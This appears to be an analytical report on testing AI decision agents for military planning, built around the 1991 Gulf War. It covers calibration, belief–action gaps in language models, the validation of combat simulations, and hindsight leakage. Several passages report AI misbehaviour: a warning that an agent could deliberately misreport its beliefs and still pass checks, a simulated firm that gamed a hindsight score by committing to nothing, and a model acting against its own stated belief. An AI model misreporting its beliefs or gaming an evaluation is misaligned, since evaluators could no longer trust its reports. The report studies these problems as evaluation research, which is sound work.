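Lower scores are better. On this one contact, the overconfident agent scores 0.01 and an agent that assigned a probability of 0.43 scores 0.32, so the worse estimate gets the better score. Over all 42 detections, the agent that always assigns 0.9 averages 0.47 and the agent that assigns 0.43 averages 0.24. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds.

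Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About nine in ten of the contacts to which an agent gives 0.9 should be launchers, but in the example only 43 per cent are. An agent that ignored the sensor and gave 0.2 to all 100 contacts would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among them. Its Brier score would be 0.16, worse than the 0.12 of an agent that applied Bayes' rule to every contact, including those the sensor missed.

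Ten cases are too few to show whether an agent is well calibrated. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to its judgement about each of ten separate contacts and is right about seven, it looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated agent would get seven or fewer right about 7 per cent of the time. Ten contacts from one convoy would be even weaker evidence, because one mistake could affect all ten judgements.

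Bayes' rule also gives a different result for Branley's tank. His observer gave "tank" 0.85 from direct observation, and the figure fell to 0.81 after the observer took the armour into account, even though tanks have armour. It fell because the 0.15 for "some other vehicle" was compatible with either reading of the armour and lost nothing, while "tank" lost the part that conflicted with "truck". If the 0.15 is instead divided equally among the three other vehicle types, and the armour reading is right 75 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a tank to 0.88. The method of combining evidence can therefore put an error into an agent's beliefs even when the sensors work as intended.

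### Testing whether a belief was justified

An agent can also be right by accident. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) uses philosophers' theories of knowledge to ask what would justify an autonomous weapon's beliefs, partly to help with legal weapon reviews. In one of her cases, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building and relies on a surveillance feed that has been accurate in the past. The enemy has secretly replaced the feed with false pictures of civilians walking past. Civilians really are walking past, so the soldier's belief is true, and she has good reason to trust the feed, but she is right only by luck.

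Devitt considers several theories, including reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. She thinks it suits systems whose inner workings nobody can fully explain, because testers can measure reliability from outside. They would run the agent through many cases from the conditions it is meant to be used in and report its accuracy for each condition separately. If only a tenth of the cases had dust, an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in dust would average over 91 per cent, which would badly mislead a commander in a dust storm.

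Devitt borrows a stricter requirement, called tracking, from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The agent should believe that civilians are present if they are, and should not believe it if they are not. Testers can run the same scene with and without the civilians, changing nothing else. With the false feed, the agent would pass the run with civilians and fail the one without, because the pictures would show civilians both times.

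A belief is apt, in Ernest Sosa's sense, when it is right because of the believer's skill. A skilled archer's hit is not apt if a gust happened to correct a bad shot. To test for aptness, testers could put real civilians in the street and also send the agent false pictures of civilians. An agent scored only on whether its belief was true would get full marks even if it had relied on the false pictures. The testers should add a reliable source, such as a second drone's camera, and then alter one source at a time. If the agent's belief follows the false pictures whatever the camera shows, it should get no credit for being right. The false feed also needs a detectable flaw, such as a repeated time stamp, so that the test doesn't penalize the agent for missing a deception that no human would have caught either.

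Devitt's last ingredient is degrees of belief, which testers can assess using the Brier score and calibration. She also suggests different standards for different actions. A drone might navigate on probabilities alone, but before a lethal attack it would need to meet a stricter standard of knowledge, with appropriate human input. Testers could raise the possible harm while keeping the evidence fixed and see whether the agent asks for more evidence. They could also cut its communications, leaving it with only its own camera. Devitt thinks a drone may have to withdraw in that situation.

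These tests don't establish how reliable a system must be. Devitt expects people to demand far more competence from an autonomous weapon than from a human in the same conditions, because thousands of copies could repeat the same error.

### Does the agent act on the belief it states?

The programs by Branley and Das stored their beliefs where a programmer could read them. A tester can ask a language model what it believes, but the answer is another output and may have little connection with the order the model gives. In 2025, Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites that work as an argument that beliefs and actions are inconsistent.

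Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a way to check whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has, without knowing what the model values. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the probability reflects all the model's information about the patient, knowing its diagnosis as well should not improve a prediction of whether the patient has the condition. Suppose an agent in a war-game gives every contact a 0.4 probability of being a launcher but attacks only some of them. If those it attacks turn out to be launchers more often than the rest, the agent must have had information that its stated probability left out.

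All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this check, though the stronger models' failures were mostly small. Using the model's action as well as its stated probability to predict the truth reduced the error by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and found only one clear violation. They warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass both checks while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

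Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, forecasting social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them has a hidden hostile role. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers and decisions well. In the best cases, one plainly stated probability gave over 90 per cent of that predictive power. Weaker models changed their decisions with the wording, and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet. The results are encouraging for testing a strong model by asking it what it believes, but the study covered single decisions rather than a campaign in which each order changes the next report.

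*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,194 decisions by a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in a simple maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. The belief–action gap is the expected value an agent loses by not choosing the best action given its own beliefs. In the launcher example, suppose the commander values a destroyed launcher at +10, a bomb wasted on a truck at −5, and holding fire at 0. If an agent believes there is a 0.2 probability that the target is a launcher and attacks anyway, its expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. Holding fire would be worth 0, so the gap is 2.

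In the maze, the average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when the model reasoned before moving. The improvement did not come from a more accurate picture of the maze, because the researchers could read the model's position less accurately from its internal activity after it reasoned. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its written reasoning, so testers should be wary of treating everything it writes after that point as the cause of its choice.

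Asking an agent for its belief before it gives an order may also change what it does. Asking in a separate conversation may produce a different belief. For the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A sensible compromise is to copy the agent at the decision point, with all its reasoning so far, then ask one copy for its belief and let the other give the order.

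Testers can repeat this with stronger and weaker evidence to find how probable a launcher must be before the agent attacks. Under the commander's values above, attacking is worthwhile once that probability exceeds one third. An agent that gives a probability of 0.43 and holds fire is either not acting on its stated belief or not using the commander's values. Asking it to choose between simple bets with fixed payoffs could help show which.

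## How well simulations reproduced and predicted the 1991 war

Once an agent departs from history in a replay, everything that follows depends on the simulator. Analysts can check a simulator against the 1991 war in two ways. The first is retrodiction, in which they recreate a past event's starting conditions in a model, run it, and compare the result with the known outcome. The second is to compare forecasts made before the war with what happened. Most of the evidence comes from ground combat, so it bears only indirectly on a replay of the air campaign.

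### Surveying and rebuilding a battle

The Battle of 73 Easting, named after a map grid line in the Iraqi desert, has the fullest record of any ground battle in the 1991 war. On the afternoon of 26 February, three company-sized troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans had 65 tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. The Iraqis had 91 tanks and BMPs (Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicles) and lost nearly all of them. The Americans lost two Bradleys, one of them to friendly fire.

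In April 1991, while American troops still held the battlefield in Iraq, a team working for the Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency went there to record what had happened. *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992) collects the team's accounts of the work. Vehicle commanders drew their routes on a gridded chart on the side of a tent, and the next day the team followed the tracks across the battlefield with the unit commanders. The team fixed positions by satellite navigation, photographed wrecks, and noted the angle of each hull and what seemed to have hit it. Spent cartridge cases and the trailing wires of TOW anti-tank missiles showed where some vehicles had fired from. Radio tapes that soldiers had recorded on their own initiative helped the team put events in order.

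The soldiers' memories were unreliable even a few weeks later. They placed a village about 800 metres from its true position. One lieutenant kept objecting, but his captains told him to sit down each time, until reconnaissance images proved him right. The team had much less information about the Iraqi side. It had no detailed Iraqi logs, and because almost every Iraqi shot missed, it often knew the direction of fire only to within 45 degrees.

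The team then rebuilt the battle in SIMNET, a network of linked vehicle simulators. Analysts specified every vehicle's position at intervals of a few minutes, and software filled in the movement between. A viewer can stop the battle, go back, and watch it from any vehicle on either side. Because the team designed this re-creation to follow the record, its agreement with the record doesn't show that it could predict a battle. Testing a combat model requires a simulation that calculates who sees and hits whom rather than copying this from the record.

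### Refighting the battle in Janus

In *73 Easting Battle Replication*, Christenson and Zirkle (1992) put the same data into Janus, an Army simulation that represents individual weapons and decides engagements partly by chance. The American vehicles followed their recorded routes and the Iraqi vehicles stayed where the survey had found them, but Janus calculated the detections, hits and losses.

Christenson and Zirkle at first expected their simulation to produce too many American losses, because they had assumed that every Iraqi vehicle had a crew, when many real crews were in bunkers. They thought they might have to leave some vehicles empty to match history, but they didn't need to. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), which builds on this work, reports average losses of two American and 86 Iraqi vehicles in its own base case.

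The closest historical comparison is the 85 Iraqi losses that Christenson and Zirkle list, made up of 57 tanks and 28 BMPs. Biddle's total of 113 for the real battle covers all armoured vehicles and includes losses in later counterattacks, which the Janus scenario left out.

The simulation matched ammunition use less well. The simulated American tanks fired 477 main-gun rounds, against 125 in the battle, and the simulated Bradleys fired 107 TOW missiles, against 80. Christenson and Zirkle had no data for the depleted-uranium rounds that the real tanks used, and the substitute rounds hit and killed less often. They had also included 21 empty sand mounds as false targets. The mismatch did not worry them, but an agent that had to plan ammunition supply would learn from this simulation to send almost four times as many main-gun rounds as the battle required, even though the losses looked right.

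They ran the battle in six versions and averaged the results of three runs of each. For each of three sets of viewing conditions, the Iraqi vehicles faced as they had historically in one version and due west, towards the attack, in the other.

In the storm, the American thermal sights, which detect heat, reached 1,500 metres or more, while Christenson and Zirkle limited ordinary optical sights to 400 metres. Turning the Iraqi vehicles west to face the attack made little difference in those conditions. In clear weather, the two sides lost vehicles at nearly one for one, and turning the Iraqi vehicles west saved nearly 20 of them. When the Iraqis also had thermal sights in the storm, they destroyed almost two American vehicles for each one they lost. When they had those sights and faced west, they destroyed about 65 of the 67 American vehicles taking part.

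Only the first version can be compared with a historical result. The clear-weather runs also kept American tactics unchanged and included no American aircraft, though Christenson and Zirkle acknowledge that real commanders would have changed their tactics and used aircraft.

### A second model, adjusted until it fitted

Daniels and Petty (2012), in *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, rebuilt two phases of the battle in VR-Forces, a commercial simulation. They entered the formations and routes, slowed the Iraqi tanks' turrets and loading, and shortened the range of all sights to 1,000 metres to represent the sandstorm. The simulated Iraqis still destroyed far more American vehicles than the real Iraqis had.

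Daniels and Petty then cut the hit probabilities of the Iraqi BMPs' guns to 25 per cent of their original values, and those of the tank guns to 10 per cent. With these changes, the Americans destroyed all 69 Iraqi vehicles in each of 30 runs and lost few or none of their own, compared with none in the real phases.

The modellers acknowledge that their only justification for the last change was that it reproduced history. The work is therefore a re-creation rather than a proper retrodiction, in which analysts make only changes they can justify on other grounds. The Department of Defense also bars validating a model with the data used to fit it, so the final match would not count as evidence that the model is valid. The developers of the VR-Forces software thought the real Iraqi troops had shot badly because of poor training, motivation and leadership, and accepted that the software should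 have had a setting for troop quality.

That may be only part of the reason. Daniels and Petty gave American thermal sights and Iraqi optical sights the same maximum range, while Christenson and Zirkle gave the Americans a large advantage. When Christenson and Zirkle removed that advantage, their simulated Iraqis also won. So the extreme cut in Iraqi gunnery may have compensated for an error in modeling the sights. Daniels and Petty would have to rerun their scenario with unequal sights to find out.

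Any retrodiction is also limited by the possibility that the historical result was a fluke. If a perfectly accurate model predicted an average of four American losses, each independent of the others, it would still give one loss or none in about 9 per cent of runs. One actual loss is therefore only moderate evidence against such a model, although it is strong evidence against a model that predicts 40.

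### Did skill and technology act together?

Biddle used Janus to explain why Coalition losses in the whole war were so low. Fewer than one Coalition soldier in 3,000 died, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the 1967 war. Most writers attributed the low losses to Western technology, and others to Iraqi weakness. Biddle argued that each had increased the other's effect, because new weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging.

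He concentrated on two Iraqi mistakes. The Republican Guard had piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in, which advertised their positions and did not stop tank rounds. Its outposts also failed to warn the main force. Weeks of bombing had taught crews to shelter away from their vehicles, so many were in bunkers when the American tanks arrived. Biddle corrected these mistakes in Janus, one at a time and then together, and also took away some American advantages:

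| Case | Iraqi mistakes | American side | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Poor positions, no warning | As in the battle | 2 |
| A | Neither | As in the battle | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | As in the battle | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | As in the battle | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| E | Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| F | Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
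| G | Poor positions, no warning | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting the positions alone added three American losses, and correcting the warning alone added almost none. Correcting both raised the losses in Janus from two to almost 50, compared with about five if the two effects had simply added up. In case A, each Iraqi tank waited below ground level with its crew ready, and rose to fire only when the crew saw a target. The American thermal sights had nothing to detect at long range, so the fight took place close up.

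Janus gives all troops American-quality skills unless the user adds mistakes, so removing the two faults in Case A left a nearly perfect defence with Iraqi equipment. Case A therefore doesn't show how the real Iraqi army would have performed if it had fixed only those two faults. The result also depended on how the simulated tanks dug in. In the Army's runs, the tanks had fixed positions with the turret exposed and no deeper hiding place behind, and the results looked more like those of Biddle's partly corrected cases.

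Several analysts disagreed, and *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) sets out their objections and answers them. Daryl Press argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was sufficient. Technology also seemed sufficient, because the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin had fought at close range and still lost heavily to modern M1A1 tanks.

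Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which normally brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions, as the Coalition did in most of its battles. He also denied that fighting at close range made the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin skilled. At least 76 of their T-72 tanks scored between four and eleven hits in total, yet still knocked out four M1A1s. Better gunners aiming for the M1A1s' thinner side armour might have destroyed many more.

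Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had based a theory of war on a computer reconstruction of one short battle and had neglected air power. Biddle answered that the simulations filled only about eight of his 40 pages, and that he had treated air power as part of the technology. His historical evidence does not depend on the Janus simulations. At the Army's National Training Center in California, for example, American units with M1A1s almost always lost to a highly trained opposing force playing T-72 units. This is good evidence that better tanks do not guarantee a victory with few losses, although a training exercise is also a kind of simulation.

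The objection applies more strongly to the numbers in the table. They are the only direct evidence of how strongly the two mistakes interacted, and only the base case can be compared with a real outcome. Biddle's explanation is plausible, but the Janus results are not enough to conclude that a well-trained Iraqi brigade would have destroyed 50 American vehicles rather than 20.

### The forecasts before the war

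Forecasters had no outcome to fit their models to, so their record is a harder test. The table uses the accounts in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*, except for retired Army colonel Trevor Dupuy's forecast, which comes from Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. "Casualties" means killed and wounded.

| Forecaster | Method | Forecast of US losses | Actual, same measure |
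|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, reported September 1990 | Reportedly Pentagon computer models | 20,000–30,000 casualties | 615 |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Loss rates from Normandy and the 1967 and 1973 wars | 4,000–10,000 casualties; 1,000 killed at the low end | 615; 148 killed |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | Mathematical combat model | 3,000–16,000 casualties; 1,049–4,136 killed | 615; 148 killed |
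| Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Staff planning estimate | 20,000 casualties; 7,000 killed | 615; 148 killed |
| Trevor Dupuy, before the war | Combat model built on historical battles | 3,337 casualties | 615 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Qualitative comparison of the two armies | Fewer than 1,000 killed | 148 killed |
| US Army planners, February 1991 | Staff planning estimate | 20,000 casualties in the first five days | At most 615 |

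The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* lists actual losses for the whole war as 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, excluding 235 deaths from accidents and other non-hostile causes. Anderson uses a lower count of 102 killed and 417 wounded. Dupuy's casualty forecast was 5.4 times the first count and 6.4 times the second. Even the low end of Epstein's range was too high, by a factor of about five for casualties and seven for deaths.

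Mearsheimer gave only an upper limit on deaths, so his forecast would have been as correct with ten deaths as with 900. His win was therefore less clear than it looks, or than newspapers made it seem. He did deserve credit for judging how much better the Coalition's troops were and for expecting the fighting to last a week or less.

The official figures were the least accurate, but they may have been meant for medical planning, where preparing for too few wounded is deadlier than preparing for too many. The earliest ones also probably assumed a frontal attack with a smaller force, a plan that commanders later abandoned. That change of plan doesn't explain the error in the February estimate, which was made after weeks of bombing and shortly before the ground attack.

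Anderson concludes that a method like Dupuy's, based on more historical data, would have served the Army better. Its predictions would have been much closer to the actual outcome of this war. But one war is little evidence for a method, and Mearsheimer came close without a quantitative model.

Dupuy also forecast that the war would last 42 days, which was about right. The match is less impressive than it seems, because the war consisted of 38 days of bombing and four days of ground fighting, a division that the Dupuy Institute says nobody foresaw.

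Some of Dupuy's error came from his inputs. He assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against 435,000 from the Coalition, but by the time of the ground attack, about 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis faced about 540,000 Coalition troops. After the war he said he had also underestimated the bombing, the surprise and the Coalition's superior fighting ability. He reran his model with new assumptions and got 70 killed and 417 wounded in the ground war. This was much closer to the actual losses, but he already knew those when he reran the model, and he did not publish the details of the new calculation.

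### A base of sand

In 1991 Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, analysts at the RAND Corporation, named a wider worry about combat models the "base of sand" problem. According to the Dupuy Institute, critics questioned whether the models' underlying methods and concepts were accurate or valid. More computing power does not fix this. A program can track every tank on a detailed map, but its casualty figures are still guesses if it has to guess how troops behave under fire.

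Biddle criticized most military assessments for concentrating on the number and technical quality of weapons and leaving out the skill of the people using them. VR-Forces lacked a troop-quality setting, which suggests that this omission had not been corrected by 2012.

Epstein defended his model on different grounds. The Iraqis had not resisted, he told the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts*, and "if the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." As logic, this is sound. A model can correctly calculate the losses in a hard fight even if no hard fight takes place. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to add the probability of each case:

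Expected casualties = P(resistance) × casualties if they resist + P(collapse) × casualties if they collapse

Suppose a hypothetical model predicts 3,000 casualties if the enemy resists and 300 if the enemy collapses, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected number is 1,650. A commander who hears only "3,000" has in effect been told that resistance is certain. The commander then has the wrong number, though the fault may lie with the person who supplied the probability rather than with the model.

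If the war did not meet the model's conditions, it did not test the model, and Epstein could not cite it as support either. The defence also fits only part of the war. Many Iraqi conscripts near the border surrendered quickly, but the Republican Guard brigade at 73 Easting returned fire and counterattacked. Biddle estimates that between 600 and 2,000 Iraqi tanks fought back across the theatre, along with at least 600 other armoured vehicles. They destroyed only 15 Coalition tanks and perhaps 25 other armoured vehicles. Even where the Iraqis resisted, Coalition losses were far below what earlier wars would have suggested, so a lack of resistance can't explain those low losses.

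### What this means for air operations

A replay of the air campaign has to represent how bombing affects crews' behavior as well as the targets it destroys. Weather kept aircraft away from 73 Easting, but earlier bombing still affected the simulated result because it had driven crews out of their vehicles. Removing that effect, in case F, raised simulated American losses from 16 to 40. A simulator that counted only the tanks that air strikes destroyed would omit this effect, and an agent would have no reason to plan for it.

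Models of air interdiction, meaning attacks on supplies and reinforcements before they reach the fighting, are especially hard to validate because success consists largely of preventing arrivals. Mahnken and Watts quoted Iraqi prisoners who thought that two or three more weeks of bombing would have forced their army to withdraw for lack of supplies, but the ground war began before this prediction could be tested. Biddle pointed out that Republican Guard bunkers held ample food, water and ammunition, and that about five divisions had managed to move into the path of the American attack. Both accounts could be right about different units, so a model that got average supplies right for the whole theatre could still be badly wrong about the division an agent was planning to attack.

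The Army re-created one strike in detail. Loral Systems' *JAYHAWK THUNDER* (1993) documents a simulation of an Army ballistic missile (ATACMS) attack on an Iraqi anti-aircraft missile site. The developers reproduced the launch and the headquarters, intelligence and communications links behind it. A user could watch messages pass between units, follow the missile on a map, and see the effect on the target in three dimensions.

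A tester could give a decision agent the messages between units, pause the re-creation before the launch order, and ask the agent for its choice. But the simulation was not interactive, so it could not continue if the agent chose another target or asked for confirmation first. The tester would also have to check the historical details, because the documentation places the Iraqi site at Kuwait City's airport in one passage and outside Basra in another.

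### Why one match is not enough

The Janus and VR-Forces simulations both produced losses close to the real ones at the Battle of 73 Easting, Janus because American sights were better and VR-Forces because Iraqi gunnery was very poor.

Suppose an agent commanded the American force and had to choose between attacking in the storm and waiting for clear weather. In Janus, waiting would remove most of the American advantage, and the two sides would lose about equal numbers of vehicles. In the adjusted VR-Forces, Iraqi gunners would shoot just as badly in clear weather, so waiting would probably look much safer. The agent would therefore be penalized for waiting in Janus but rewarded for it in VR-Forces. The historical result cannot show which simulator is right, because the battle took place in a storm.

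Testing a model on more battles would help, provided that the testers stopped adjusting it between them. The other battles of 1991 are not varied enough, since the Coalition won nearly all of them with very few losses. A model that simply made Iraqi troops ineffective would pass every time. Records from the National Training Center, where the side with the better tanks usually lost, would be a harder test. Besides final losses, testers should compare the range at which each side first saw the other, the time before the Iraqis returned fire, and the ammunition used. At 73 Easting, comparing the number of tank rounds fired revealed an error in Janus that was not apparent from the losses.

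## Replays that a language model can recognise

A language model learns by predicting the words in a vast collection of text, and a collection gathered in the 2020s will include histories, memoirs and official studies of the 1991 war. A model playing a planner in January 1991 may therefore have learned how the campaign ended, even if testers keep all later documents out of the replay. Hindsight leakage occurs when an agent uses knowledge of events after the scenario's date. It probably helps an agent most at the decision points that historians have written about most, which testers are also likely to choose.

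### A simulated firm with knowledge of the future

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) is a detailed attempt to measure the leak in business strategy. It took a simulated technology firm through nine eras, with starting dates from 1990 to 2040. Language models played sixteen roles in the firm, including a Red Team assigned to attack every proposal.

At the start of each era, the firm received a briefing that was supposed to contain only facts from before that date. Three departments proposed strategies, the Red Team attacked them, and the chief executive decided what the firm should become. For the six eras that began between 1990 and 2020, a judge then described what had happened and scored the decision out of ten on each of five criteria: how well the firm had recognised the coming technology, its timing, its choice of what to build, its willingness to change and its freedom from hindsight.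 The judge also recorded lessons for the firm to use later and wrote the next briefing. The other three eras, one in the present and two in the future, had no historical outcome for comparison.

Ghosh ran the whole sequence four times, once with Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with Luna 6, with the same model playing the firm and the judge in each run. In every run the total score, out of 100, rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points per era over the historical eras. The mark for freedom from hindsight tended to fall as the total rose, so the higher scores may not mean that the firm was learning from experience. The correlation was −0.58 across the 24 historical decisions, after allowing for differences between runs. It stayed negative when Ghosh recalculated each total as a simple sum of the marks, even though including the hindsight mark in that sum should make the correlation more positive.

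The firm may really have improved, or the model may have named the winners more easily in later eras because it had read more about recent technology. Ghosh concludes that tests on historical eras cannot distinguish between these explanations. The four runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the later ones probably had access to the first run's records. One later run reused several company names from the first.

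Leakage can also enter through the briefing, even if every fact in it predates the replayed decision. One briefing for January 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposal led to the World Wide Web, but a writer who did not know that would have had little reason to highlight it. People can leak hindsight in the same way. During a service outage, a human operator wrote one of the firm's decisions for January 2020 and described a development that should make the firm change course. The description fitted GPT-3, which came out five months later.

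The judge's knowledge caused another problem. In all 24 historical decisions, the judge gave the firm a higher mark for recognising the coming technology than for choosing what to build, by 1.9 points on average. Ghosh's explanation is that the boards saw the change coming but stayed close to what the firm already owned, as management research finds in real companies. That may be true, but the judge knew which ideas had succeeded, and a reader who knows that can find a successful prediction in almost any list that is long enough. The three departments put forward six ideas in each era and suggested watching others. In one run's 2008 memos, the revival of neural networks was only something to watch.

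Penalising hindsight also distorted the scores. In one run, the Red Team set numerical conditions that every project had to meet, and the firm spent fifty simulated years on small trials without ever building a product. It still had the highest average score for the historical eras, entirely because of its hindsight mark. Without that mark, the four firms average between 51.3 and 54.0 points out of 80, and the cautious firm comes last. These differences are small, but an agent can clearly avoid signs of hindsight by committing to very little.

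### What carries over to a campaign

Ghosh's figures describe simulated firms and should not be used as leakage rates for military agents. The judge had to decide where an industry's profits had gone over about six years, and its figures for the firm's revenues were guesses. A campaign replay can use narrower questions with firmer answers, such as whether a division had moved by nightfall.

Choosing what to put in the briefing is probably harder for a campaign, because a headquarters receives far more reports in a day than testers are likely to reproduce. If a briefing for 12 February 1991 gives a full page to one bunker in Baghdad, the agent can infer that something happened there. Testers could weaken this clue by including equally detailed reports on many similar targets.

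Testers can also fix a list of questions in advance and ask the agent for a probability on each, as with the launcher detections earlier, instead of having a judge look for signs of foresight afterwards. The list must include events that seemed likely at the time but never happened, or an agent could do well by giving every event a high probability. Ghosh recommends using separate people or models to write the briefings and score the decisions, and taking the judge from a different family of models. He also proposes a program that flags terms first used after the scenario's date. It would catch a planner in January 1991 who mentioned "Gulf War syndrome", but not one who acted on later knowledge without using any later terms.

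Given the rise in the firm's scores, testers could also compare the model's scores on famous decisions with its scores on obscure ones of similar difficulty from the same week. Much higher scores on the famous decisions would suggest that the model was recalling them.

### Agreement with history

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) set out to build the first simulation of historical events that used several language models together. Each agent represented a country in the First World War, the Second World War or China's Warring States period, and the researchers planned to judge the simulation partly by comparing its results with the historical record. A profile described each country's leadership, military capability, resources, history, key policies and public morale. Their example for Prussia before the First World War includes a foreign policy "geared toward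 aggression and military expansion". Historians still argue about how far Germany wanted that war, so a profile like this gives an agent a disputed later judgement of the country whose decisions it is supposed to make.

In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-created the thirteen days of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A language model wrote a script for reproducing the crisis, and agents acted it out. The simulation ended like the real crisis, in peace with continuing tension. A text-comparison program scored the agents' decisions 53.5 for similarity to the real ones, and the language model GPT-5 mini scored them 72.5.

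This match is weak evidence of judgement. Accounts of the crisis were almost certainly in the models' training data, and Guo and colleagues kept adjusting the inputs in response to earlier results. Their procedure also includes a "director" program that detects departures from the storyline and introduces a new event to bring the agents back. An agent in such a simulation could make poor decisions and still reach the historical outcome.

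The researchers then made Kennedy consistently hardline. Small clashes broke out between 23 and 24 October, and the simulation ended in limited conflict, so the models were not just reciting the ending they knew. But the instruction itself suggests that conflict should become more likely, and there is no historical record to show whether a hardline Kennedy would have had that effect. The similarity scores fell only to 50.9 and 66.3, although one simulation had ended in peace and the other in fighting. A tester who relied on those scores could easily mistake a simulation that ended in limited conflict for a fairly close match with history.

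Agreement with history can even count against an agent. Suppose that an agent with sound judgement would make the historical choice at 70 per cent of decision points, because the real commanders were sometimes wrong or had equally good alternatives. An agent relying on recall would make it at 95 per cent. If the decisions are independent, the probability of ten matches out of ten is:

Judgement: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

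Recall: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

On these invented figures, a perfect record is about 21 times as likely to come from recall as from judgement.

### Making the model forget, or disguising the war

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to behave as if the date were January 1991. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only causally connected to the question. A model might avoid mentioning the war's outcome and still expect Iraqi troops to surrender.

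Engineers can also retrain a model to remove a subject, which researchers call unlearning. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes a project that erased Harry Potter from a fairly small model in about an hour on one graphics processor, but it also cites a later benchmark on which no method made a model behave as if it had never learned the material. A war would probably be harder to remove than a series of novels, because engineers would have to remove the war without also removing what a planner needs to know about aircraft, deserts and Iraq.

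Testers can instead change the names of people, places and weapons. This takes little work, but the pattern of the war remains. Many human readers would recognise it from an invaded oil state, a large coalition and weeks of bombing. Removing more details makes recognition harder, but it also takes out things that a real planner knew, such as how Iraq had fought Iran in the 1980s. After the run, testers should ask the agent which war the scenario resembles. A correct answer means the disguise has failed, but an agent that names no war may still have drawn on what it had read.

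A stronger test changes a fact so that the historical choice becomes wrong. The F-111F crews' night attacks on tanks depended on the metal being warmer than the sand. Testers could give the agent two versions of an evening in February 1991, identical except that one includes a trial report showing that tanks and sand now look alike on the sensor. If the agent recommends night attacks on tanks in both versions, it is either recalling history or ignoring the report. A changed recommendation suggests that it has at least used the report, but testers would need many such pairs because a single change could happen by chance.

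Altering a fact in a replay takes expert labour, and the historical record no longer covers the changed scenario. Someone has to work out what else the altered fact would change, and experts have to agree that the historical choice is now wrong. A clumsy alteration might also let the agent detect the tampering.

Ghosh proposes going further and inventing an era's entire technological history. The model would have no real future to remember, so any hindsight the judge reported would be a false alarm. The number of false alarms would help the tester decide how far to trust the judge elsewhere. A wholly fictional campaign could serve the same purpose, but the tester could not compare the agent's decisions and their outcome with those of real commanders.

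### Models and events on either side of the cut-off date

Some developers train models from scratch on text from before a fixed date. Yakura and colleagues used one called Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained only on English text published before 1930. A little information about later events can still get into such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports knowledge of up to 0.1 per cent of later events in the largest ones by a strict criterion, and 0.9 per cent by a looser one.

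The larger drawback is that Talkie is less capable. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the best recent general models scored over 90 per cent on knowledge of the period, while Talkie struggled even to fill in missing words. Yakura and colleagues add that Talkie is less coherent in long conversations, which would be a serious handicap in a 43-day campaign.

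There may be no suitable model for 1991. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists one family with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946 and another with a model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Training data that ends in 1946 contains nothing about Scuds or stealth aircraft, and data that ends in 1999 could include eight years of writing about the war. A developer could train a new model on text up to the end of 1990, but armed forces would be unlikely to field it, so its decisions would reveal little about the judgement of the current model they did intend to use. Comparing the two models would not isolate the effect of hindsight, because they would also differ in size and training.

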